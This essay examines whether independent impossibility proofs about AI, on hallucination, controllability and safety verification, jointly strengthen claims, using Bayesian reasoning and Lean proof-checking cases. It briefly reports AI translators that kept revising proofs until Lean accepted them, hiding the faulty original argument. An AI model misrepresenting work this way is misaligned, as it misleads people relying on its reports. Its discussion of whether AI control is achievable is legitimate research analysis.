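# Does agreement among independent impossibility proofs strengthen claims about AI limits?

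## What does an impossibility proof show, and what must be added to reach a claim about AI?

An impossibility proof shows mathematically that no system in a defined class can meet a defined requirement. In 1936, for example, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Researchers have since applied the same kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence. Some have published proofs that language models, the systems behind chatbots, must sometimes hallucinate, or produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Others have published proofs that nobody can certify an AI system as safe or guarantee its alignment, meaning that it does what people want.

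These proofs come from different mathematical frameworks, such as computability theory, statistics and game theory. Several authors argue that a limit is more likely to be real if proofs in different frameworks arrive at it. This inference is the argument from agreement. It resembles trusting a measurement more when different instruments give the same reading. However, proofs in different frameworks can still share a premise, just as different instruments can share a fault.

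### The argument as its defenders make it

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) makes the broadest version of the argument in *On Controllability of AI*. He asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own, and concludes that complete control is impossible. Part of his case is the paradox that an AI that follows orders literally will fail to follow the order "Disobey!" whatever it does. He then looks outside AI, surveying thirteen fields for further evidence. He cites Conant and Ashby's theorem, from control theory, that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He also cites Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, which rules out any satisfactory way of combining individual rankings into one ranking for society, and Wolpert's result, from physics, that no device can control itself. He writes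 that a solution to the control problem would imply that "multiple established results are wrong, a highly unlikely outcome".

The list mixes theorems with informal claims. It includes Arrow's theorem, but the engineering entry is a quotation to the effect that anything that can fail will fail, and the astronomy entry is a warning that nobody could decontaminate a message from aliens with certainty. Yampolskiy concedes that he had to "cherry-pick quotes" and advises readers to go to the originals. He also limits his analysis to what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), keeps the appeal to evidence from "multiple domains".

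The weak point is the inference that solving the control problem would make established results false. Controlling an AI system that never has to merge rankings in the way Arrow described would not contradict Arrow's theorem. Yampolskiy grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, and its existence refutes no result in his thirteen fields. So an AI could be controllable even though all the theorems on his list are true, unless someone shows that at least one of them covers the systems and the kind of control in question.

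Other writers make the argument in narrower forms. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, reviews five kinds of limit to argue that complete control is unattainable, and *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents what it calls "five independent mathematical proofs". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites computational and statistical results that "together establish" the inevitability of hallucination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) lists proofs about hallucination from several frameworks as a "theoretical ceiling". Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, cite three results about regulating and observing systems and suggest that, "taken all together", these results point to a general difficulty of control.

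Karpowicz (2025) gives the most careful version of the argument from agreement in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. He derives a similar obstruction in three settings (an idealised auction among a model's components, a probabilistic scoring scheme, and the transformer architecture of language models) and calls the recurrence his "central evidence" that the limit is structural. He adds that each setting has its own hypotheses, that he has not shown the three to be one mechanism, and that the recurrence does not prove that every model or every query must fail. By contrast, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes two of his own barriers as "two faces of one obstruction rather than independent results". Deciding which description fits a given set of proofs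 requires examining their assumptions.

### A contradiction and its parts

Every impossibility proof involves a class of systems, a requirement and some background assumptions. The proof shows that a contradiction follows if the assumptions hold and a system in the class meets the requirement. It therefore establishes only that, if the assumptions hold, no system in the class meets the requirement.

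A fairness result that is also on Yampolskiy's list can be checked by hand. Alexandra Chouldechova proved it, and so, separately, did Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. Suppose a bank uses a program to flag loan applicants who will default. In one group of 100 people 50 will default, and in another group of 100 only 20 will. The program has the same error rates in both groups, flagging 80 per cent of those who will default and 20 per cent of those who will not. In the first group it flags 40 defaulters and 10 others, so a flag is right 80 per cent of the time. In the second it flags 16 defaulters and 16 others, so a flag is right half the time. The researchers proved that no classifier can equalise both error rates and how often a flag is right, unless the classifier is perfect or the groups have equal default rates. A bank can also decide that it does not need all three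 kinds of equality.

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, takes apart contradictions of this kind in physics, where "no-go theorem" is the usual name for an impossibility result. He distinguishes five elements:

- The goal, G, is what somebody hoped to achieve, or hoped to rule out.
- The framework, F, is the setting of the derivation: pure mathematics, a particular physical theory, or a model.
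- The physical assumptions, P, are the claims about the world that enter the derivation.
- The mathematical structure, M, is what represents those claims, along with the tools and the logic of the derivation.
- The background, B, consists of well-supported physical beliefs that play no part in the derivation but may clash with its result.

On his definition a no-go result exists when a consequence of P, represented by M within F, is inconsistent with G or with B.

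The scheme applies easily to AI. Suppose G is the hope of building a checker that reads the code of any AI agent and reports whether the agent will ever delete a protected file. F is computability theory, and P includes the claim that the agent can run any program with no time limit. M includes the decision to represent the agent as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. B might include the belief that the checker must approve some agents, because one that blocks them all never approves a dangerous agent but is useless.

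A contradiction among these elements means that at least one of them must be given up, but the derivation doesn't show which. The choice depends on how much independent support each has, and Dardashti points out that scientists can reasonably rank them differently. Giving up G ends a research programme. Giving up P may be a smaller loss than it seems, because an assumption is often a conjunction and only one half needs to be dropped. A framework cannot be false, but a researcher can ask whether the result still holds in another one. Dardashti thinks M is the most neglected element. In his main case, physicists gave up on combining two kinds of symmetry until others, with different aims, did it by using a more general algebra. He concludes that no-go theorems are, at first, "unreliable tools in stopping research programmes" and more useful for showing what to try next.

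He also notes that a proof that one goal is impossible does not automatically count against a weaker goal, even if achieving the first would also have achieved the second. In AI, a proof that no checker is right about every agent leaves open whether a checker could be right about the agents that one company builds.

Unlike in physics, where P describes a world that nobody designed, engineers choose much of what P describes in AI. For example, Gumbau Mezquita discusses a proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI systems to finite architectures that always halt. He objects that the restriction makes one fixed system checkable but guarantees nothing about what that system later turns itself into. No theorem settles this disagreement, which is about which systems people will build and what they need to know about them.

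### Computability, complexity and learning

Most of these proofs draw on a few ideas from computer science. A function is computable if some program stops with the right output for every input. Doubling a number, for example, is computable. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program always stops with the right answer. Whether a number is prime is decidable, since a program can try dividing it by every smaller number above 1.

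Turing's 1936 result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. For over three centuries, no mathematician could say whether the search would end, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and thereby showed that it never does. To prove that no general method exists, suppose a program H always answers the question correctly. We can then build a program D that takes the code of any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D runs on its own code, it therefore loops if H answers that it stops, and stops if H answers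 that it loops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

One undecidable problem yields many more through reduction, a method that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) uses a reduction that he credits to Alfonseca and colleagues. For any program that may or may not halt, he constructs a new program that runs the original and performs a forbidden action if the original stops. The new program is safe exactly when the original never stops. A checker that could judge the safety of every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable, so no such checker exists. The direction of a reduction is easy to get backwards. Turning halting questions into safety questions shows that safety is at least as hard to decide as halting, but turning safety questions into halting questions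 would not show this.

Rice's theorem covers all such cases. It states that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and some lack it. "Outputs zero on every input" is such a property. By contrast, Gumbau Mezquita notes that whether a machine's description has at most 100 states is decidable, because this is a fact about the description and a checker can count the states. The theorem rules out a single procedure that decides such a property for all programs. It does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program has a particular property, so Yampolskiy's tic-tac-toe player is not a counterexample.

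Decidable problems can still be out of practical reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the travelling-salesman problem as deciding whether some tour visits every city on a list exactly once within a given total distance. Checking a proposed tour takes only simple addition, but trying every tour of twenty cities would mean checking about 60 million billion round trips. Complexity theorists write P for the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. (This P is unrelated to Dardashti's.) They write NP for the problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one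 for every problem in NP. Almost all experts doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. NP-hardness is a weaker barrier than undecidability because it rests on this unproved conjecture and leaves small instances solvable.

Both kinds of result usually concern the worst case, meaning the hardest input of a given size, however rare. The average case can be much easier. For example, one simple way to sort a list is to take the first item, split the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeat on each part. This takes roughly 25 million comparisons for a million items in random order, but about 500 billion if the list is already in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* observe that worst-case figures are often the more reliable guide unless something fairly specific is known about which inputs are likely.

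Learning from samples is also limited by information. A learner sees examples labelled by an unknown rule and must find a rule that rarely errs on new examples from the same source. Suppose the unknown rule is that applicants pass if they score above some cut-off. A learner can set its own cut-off at the lowest passing score it has seen. It will err on more than 5 per cent of new applicants only if all its samples missed the band of scores just above the true cut-off that contains 5 per cent of applicants. With 60 samples, the chance of that is at most 0.95 to the power of 60, which is under 5 per cent. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant called this "probably approximately correct" learning, and he also required the learner to finish in polynomial time. An impossibility proof in this field specifies a class of possible rules and shows that no learner can meet this standard with a feasible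 number of samples, or in a feasible amount of time.

### Three questions that agreement might bear on

Suppose two proofs in different frameworks both conclude that AI systems cannot do a particular thing. Their agreement might make it more likely that the theorems are true, that their formal terms fit real AI systems, or that the limit matters in practice. These are separate questions, and evidence on one can be irrelevant to another.

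Yampolskiy's remark about established results addresses only the first of the three questions, the mathematical one of whether the theorems are true. The classical theorems are hardly in doubt, and nobody rejects his conclusion because they think Turing or Arrow made a mistake.

A theorem's fit to AI depends on a bridging assumption, the claim that its formal terms match the real systems and properties it is said to be about. Yampolskiy relies heavily on such an assumption when he applies Rice's theorem to AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had objected that engineers do not face an arbitrary machine and can design one with safety in mind. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but argues that few researchers work on safety. A leading machine-learning conference draws some 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, which suggests that about 1 per cent of researchers work on safety.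 Even if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, he estimates about a 91 per cent chance that someone else will build the first general AI and that it will be, in effect, an arbitrary program. This argument rests on estimates rather than mathematics, and the inference is shaky even if the estimates are right. A system built by careless people is still a particular system, and Rice's theorem does not rule out establishing facts about a particular system.

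Pérez-Acle is unusually explicit about when his theorem applies to an AI agent. He writes that three conditions must hold: the agent submits code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed bound on running time; the rule concerns the program's visible behaviour rather than its text; and every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check. Safeguards already in use avoid the theorem by changing one of these conditions. The Ethereum blockchain limits the computation in every transaction, and the eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's core, rejects some safe ones. However, Franco and Gershenson prove that although bounding an agent's context, values and running time makes safety decidable, checking it remains intractable in the worst case.

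The requirement in the theorem must also match the one in the claim about AI. Karpowicz defines hallucination as confidence beyond what a model's components support, and he notes that such confidence can accompany a correct answer. So even if his theorem is true and describes real transformers exactly, it doesn't follow that they must state falsehoods.

A limit can be real but rare, so its practical importance must be shown separately. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states both points in its title. By Karpowicz's account, hallucinations can be made negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to measure how often his own obstruction occurs. Among those whose behaviour he could settle, about 1.6 per cent performed the forbidden action, and running each program for 128 steps caught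 every one. Yet for any fixed number of steps, somebody can write a program that waits one step longer before performing the action. He concludes that the obstruction is rare on ordinary programs and certain on programs written to defeat the checker.

The low rate is therefore less reassuring if a person or system is looking for the bad cases. Yampolskiy compares AI safety with cryptography, where analysts assume an opponent who searches for the weakest point. If that comparison is apt, averages over random programs are of little use, though they may capture most of what matters for a chatbot that answers everyday questions. A computability proof typically shows that a bad input exists, while a statistical proof can quantify how often errors occur, so two proofs that both use the word "inevitable" may give a user very different expectations.

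## What does a second proof of the same theorem add?

The simplest kind of agreement is between two proofs of the same theorem. One correct proof is enough to establish a theorem, but people make mistakes, so a second proof can reassure readers that the result doesn't depend on an error. It can also explain more, or reach the conclusion from weaker premises.

### The arithmetic of error

If two proofs each have a 5 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are fatally flawed is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent.

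Now suppose that both proofs use the same lemma (an intermediate result) from an earlier paper, and that the lemma has a 4 per cent chance of being false. If each proof still has a 5 per cent risk of failing overall, the risk from its other steps must be about 1.04 per cent. Both proofs fail if the lemma is false, or if it is true and each proof has a separate flaw. The chance of this is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104², or about 4.01 per cent. The second proof therefore reduces the doubt from 5 per cent to about 4. A reader who overlooked the shared lemma would put the remaining doubt at 0.25 per cent, about a sixteenth of the correct figure.

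The same caution applies when researchers reach a surprising result separately, as with the two claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems.

These figures give the chance that neither proof works, not the chance that the theorem is false. In *Why Prove it Again?*, the historian of mathematics Dawson (2015) remarks that many arguments later judged faulty had reached correct results.

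### Why mathematicians re-prove theorems

Avigad, in *Mathematical Method and Proof*, argues that if proofs served only to establish truth, we could not explain why mathematicians so often value a new proof of a theorem already proved. Stenger (2015), reviewing Dawson's book, mentions a list of 196 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers leave when divided, and nobody needs that many to be sure the theorem is true. Some mathematicians once disapproved of second proofs. Dhombres (1993) describes a tradition, associated with the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld, in which proving a result in two ways was "a mortal sin" because only one natural path could lead to it.

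Dawson lists several main motives for proving a theorem again, including correcting errors, filling gaps, making an argument clearer, and removing unnecessary or controversial assumptions. One of his examples is a theorem about the determinant, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant of a product of two tables equals the product of their determinants. A proof that simplifies the tables row by row is easy to follow, but it requires being able to divide by any number except zero. A direct calculation is harder to read but also works where division can fail, such as in the arithmetic of hours on a clock.

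A proof with weaker premises could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose one proof shows that no program with unlimited memory can do a certain task, and a second shows the same for programs with limited memory. The second covers real computers, which the first may not. A third proof that kept the assumption of unlimited memory but simplified the algebra would not extend the result to more computers.

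It is also unclear how to count proofs. Dawson says that two proofs intuitively differ if they use different concepts or tactics, and that logicians have made little progress towards a formal test. He does treat proofs as different if their premises are not logically equivalent. Stenger says that different proofs often prove different things, and doubts that anyone could say exactly how many proofs a much-proved theorem has. An author who announces five independent proofs is therefore relying on a judgement about what counts as a separate proof.

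### What machine checking settles

Mathematicians can also guard against error by having a computer check every step of a proof. Thomas Hales did this for his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. According to *a polemical overreach* (2019), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, people had described the original proof as 99 per cent certain. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales recalls that the formal version took about 20 work-years. AI has since made such work much faster. He reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, took 11 days.

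Anthropic wrote that proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks each inference. The kernel can have bugs, so users often run a second checker written by someone else. As with proofs, a second checker adds less assurance the more likely it is to share the first one's flaws.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as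 the kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concludes that second checkers have achieved little, since he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies, in effect, that the false proof needed two distinct bugs, and that the checker nanoda caught every other kernel mistake found in a deliberate search afterwards. His evidence is good but limited. Multiplying the two checkers' risks of error assumes that nobody is looking for a file that passes both, and the file with the false proof combined exactly those two bugs.

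Lean's developers responded with stronger checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent if set theory is. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so a second version, con-ron, uses a different programming language and compiler.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted it. This leaves almost no doubt about the derivation, so a second proof would add little certainty. It could still add understanding, which De Toffoli and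 Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, find missing from the first.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person must check that the statement means what people think it means. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

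That slip would at least stop anyone from proving the theorem, but other slips make a theorem easier to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning that some point has a value at least as high as every point's. Swapping the order of "some point" and "every point" gives the statement that for every point, there is some point with a value at least as high. This is trivially true, since we can choose the same point both times. In the paper's pilot study, 19 per cent of the formal statements that an AI system produced had drifted from the original meaning.

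An expert can usually catch such errors by reading the statement, which may be short even when the proof is enormous. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had vetted its formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, long before Alpöge's proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already reported that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof established exactly this statement.

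Other cases are harder. According to Xena, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did.

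A further problem is that an AI system can correct a faulty written proof while translating it into Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a system a bad proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. When they asked the system to write this argument in Lean, it found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean's approval was therefore no evidence that the argument they had supplied was correct.

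Translating a proof into Lean can hide its mistakes. In a test of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about ten times as high. A common cause of the misrepresented errors was that the system kept revising a step until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake.

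Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work showing that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One written lemma controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. In a second case, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct.

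A Lean proof that departs from the written argument is in effect a second proof of the same theorem. It shows that the theorem is true but not that the written proof is correct, so a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the written lemmas still has to check it.

The paper also argues that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Its example is a text that defines a number as the smallest n for which some equation has no solution, then states a simple fact about that number. If no such n exists, the text is meaningless and a faithful translator should refuse it. No program can recognise every such case. This is itself an impossibility proof about AI but, like Rice's theorem, it doesn't prevent an expert from settling a particular case.

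A Lean version of an AI impossibility proof would also leave its bridging assumption unchecked. For example, Lean could confirm every step of Karpowicz's proof without showing that his definition of hallucination matches what users mean by the word.

### Two fairness proofs with one root

The fairness results introduced earlier show what a second proof can and cannot add to a claim about algorithms. In 2016, Chouldechova published one, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published the other. Both followed a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Its developer answered that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups.

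Chouldechova's result follows from counting people. Take the bank that flags loan applicants who it expects to default, and let:

- p be the base rate, the share of a group who will default;
- FNR be the false negative rate, the share of defaulters whom the program misses;
- FPR be the false positive rate, the share of non-defaulters whom it flags;
- PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right.

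Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the bank wants a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. In the group with a base rate of 50 per cent, the formula gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. In the group with a base rate of 20 per cent, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent. Creditworthy people in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged, and the bank can't avoid this without giving up its PPV or FNR target in at least one group.

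Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan considered risk scores instead of flags. They required the scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 default. They also required the average score to be the same in both groups for defaulters (y) and for non-defaulters (x). Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If the base rates differ, x and y can be the same in both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

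Both proofs thus depend on the same factor, p/(1 − p), the odds of default. The second adds almost no confidence that the first is correct, since anyone can check a few lines of algebra, but it does add scope. Suppose a program flags 80 per cent of the defaulters in each group and nobody else. Every flag is right and the error rates are equal, so this imperfect program avoids Chouldechova's conflict. It still faces the other one, because 10 of the 60 unflagged people in the first group default, compared with 4 of 84 in the second, and calibrated scores would have to reflect that difference. The common summary, that only perfect prediction or equal base rates avoid the conflict, is therefore accurate for scores but slightly overstates the result for flags.

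Later researchers asked what happens if a lender requires only some of the three kinds of equality, or only approximate equality. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss et al., 2017) shows that calibration is compatible with equalising one kind of error, but that doing so amounts to replacing some of an existing classifier's predictions with random ones.

Accepting small differences is more promising. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a model can nearly meet all their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, but a lender may accept a fairly loose approximation. With base rates of 30 and 25 per cent, and the same PPV and FNR as before, Chouldechova's formula gives false positive rates of 8.6 and 6.7 per cent, a gap of about two percentage points. Bell and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tested this idea on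 five real datasets and found many models that met all three kinds of requirement within a small margin.

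## How much should agreement between different frameworks raise confidence?

The two fairness proofs shared a factor that was easy to find because the proofs were so similar. Proofs from different frameworks can look unrelated. One may treat an AI system as a Turing machine and another as a learner with a limited number of samples, and neither relies on the other's algebra. They also prove different theorems, so the claim they jointly support is about real systems. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, to work out how strongly they support it.

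### A worked example

Bayes' rule takes the prior odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some limit on AI is real, which means odds of 1 to 4. Researchers then study the question in five frameworks and find an impossibility proof in each. Assume that they were certain to find all five if the limit is real. If it is not real, they may still find a proof in a framework because its formal terms do not fit real systems. Assume that the chance of this is 0.3 for each framework, independently of the others. The five proofs then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.3⁵, or just over 411, and the reader's confidence that the limit is real should rise from 20 to 99 per cent.

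Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance, if the limit is not real, that the frameworks share an assumption that makes all of them yield a proof anyway. The likelihood ratio for n proofs becomes:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ)

| Number of proofs | Ratio with a possible shared assumption | Reader's new probability | Ratio without one | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 3.3 | 45% |
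| 2 | 5.5 | 58% | 11 | 74% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 67% | 37 | 90% |
| 5 | 9.8 | 71% | 411 | 99% |

If the proofs may share an assumption, the ratio stays below 10 and the reader's probability stays below 72 per cent, however many proofs there are. Five proofs nearly rule out separate accidents, but they do nothing to rule out the shared assumption. If the limit is not real, there is a 98 per cent chance that the shared assumption explains the agreement among the five proofs.

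A sixth proof would raise the reader's probability from 71.0 per cent to only 71.3 per cent if it might rest on the same assumption, but to 89 per cent if it clearly did not.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 10 per cent chance of a shared assumption. If that chance is 1 per cent, five proofs raise the reader's confidence to 95 per cent, but if it is 30 per cent, they raise it only to 45 per cent. After the first few proofs, investigating what they share is more useful than looking for another one.

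### Why different methods may not be independent

Philosophers of science call a result robust if researchers reach it again by different methods or from different assumptions. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two senses in which such methods can be independent. The methods may use different materials, theories or assumptions. Or they may be probabilistically independent: once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning the result of one method does not change the probability of the other's result. Multiplying likelihood ratios requires probabilistic independence, and a difference in materials or theories does not guarantee it.

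Different methods can agree because they share a source of error. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had found a structure, the mesosome, inside bacteria. It appeared under both electron and light microscopes, and biochemists purified it and studied it in several species. Most scientists now think it was an artefact, and Stegenga and Menon attribute the agreement to a sample-preparation technique that the methods shared.

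A shared step can also weaken the evidence for a true conclusion. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence, including chemical analysis, the effects of enzymes and the absorption of ultraviolet light, that DNA could turn one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that all six tests used material purified in the same way, and that the chemical tests could have missed protein making up as much as 5 per cent of it, which might have been the real cause. The critics were right about the evidence, but biologists now accept the conclusion. Likewise, if several AI impossibility proofs turned out to share a doubtful assumption, they would support one another less, but the limit could still be real.

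Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods ever rely on completely separate theories, but they point out that a shared theory does no harm if it is practically certain. Agreement between two proofs counts for no less because both rely on arithmetic, or on Turing's theorem about the halting problem, but it may count for much less if both assume that an AI system has unlimited memory.

Two pieces of evidence can even support a hypothesis separately and count against it together. In an example from the same paper, half the suspects in a murder case come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood. For the other suspects, both figures are 40 per cent. Given either clue alone, the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla rises from 50 to 60 per cent. But only 20 per cent of the La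 Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33 per cent. The laboratory tests for hair and blood have nothing in common, so a check for shared equipment would not have revealed the problem.

Agreement among proofs can behave similarly. The worked example assumed that a real limit yields a proof in every framework, but some frameworks may be too crude to capture a real limit. Suppose instead that a real limit yields a proof in each framework with probability 0.6, and that the 10 per cent chance of a shared assumption applies whether or not the limit is real. Three proofs from three frameworks then raise the reader's confidence in the limit from 20 per cent to 37 per cent, but five from five raise it only to 29 per cent. With frameworks this unreliable, perfect agreement starts to look more like the result of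 a shared assumption than of a real limit.

*The Unity of Robustness* (Dethier 2022) uses a general formula that allows for such dependence. The formula multiplies the two separate likelihood ratios, then corrects for how much more often the two results occur together than they would if they were unrelated. In the original worked example, each proof has a ratio of 2.7, and 2.7 × 2.7 is 7.3. If the limit is not real, both proofs appear with probability 0.181, whereas unrelated proofs would both appear with probability 0.37 × 0.37, or 0.137. The first probability is 1.32 times the second, so the correct ratio is 7.3 divided by 1.32, or 5.5.

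### Ruling out a rival explanation

Scientists can seldom work out how likely two results are to occur together, and they often find agreement convincing without trying to do so. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that a new result strengthens the case when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier ones, and that independence is the wrong thing to look for.

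His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He suspected that the pollen's unusual shape was the cause, but grains from other plants moved too. He then saw the same motion in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter. The physicist Jean Perrin later used this history to argue that the motion came from unseen movements within the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

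These experiments were far from independent, because someone who believed in the vital force and had seen several pollens move would confidently have expected the next one to move. The mineral experiment was informative because the same believer would have expected no movement. Schupbach shows that the gain from such a result depends on how plausible the rival explanation was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence, so ruling out an explanation that nobody took seriously adds little.

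This explains the difference between the two possible sixth proofs in the worked example. Only the proof that does without the shared assumption rules out the main remaining rival. It also suggests that counting the frameworks behind a set of AI impossibility proofs is less useful than asking, for each proof, which doubt about the earlier ones would have led us to expect it to fail.

### Do theorems behave like measurements?

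Schupbach intends his account to cover theorems and mathematical models as well as experiments. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether agreement among models can raise confidence in this way. The arguments in that debate also apply to impossibility proofs, because each proof describes a simplified system.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, contrasts models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the person on them weighed something else. The person's weight causes the readings, so it explains why they agree. But nothing comparable links the world to a model's conclusion. If several models with different false assumptions reach the same conclusion, their agreement remains puzzling even if the conclusion is true. By the same reasoning, a real limit on AI does not cause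 a theorem about Turing machines. It can help explain the theorem only under the bridging assumption that Turing machines resemble real AI systems in the relevant respects.

Harris also disputes a claim by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni that models with the same central assumption but different simplifications can give independent support to a result. On the first reading Harris considers, this requires that, once we know the result is true in the world, learning that one model yields it should not change our expectations about the next model. She replies that it plainly should, because if one model has produced the result, we have good reason to expect it from another with the same central assumption. The same is not true of scales, because we knew beforehand that they were built to measure weight.

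In a later paper, *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) argues that Schupbach's account cannot rescue many of these cases either. Suppose that two climate models represent clouds in incompatible ways and both predict strong warming. The fact that strong warming will happen explains their agreement only if both models are reliable on this point, and not by luck. If we think that at most one of two incompatible models could be reliable in this way, the explanation fails. If we instead think that the difference between them doesn't affect the prediction, we already expected them to agree, so the second model rules nothing out.

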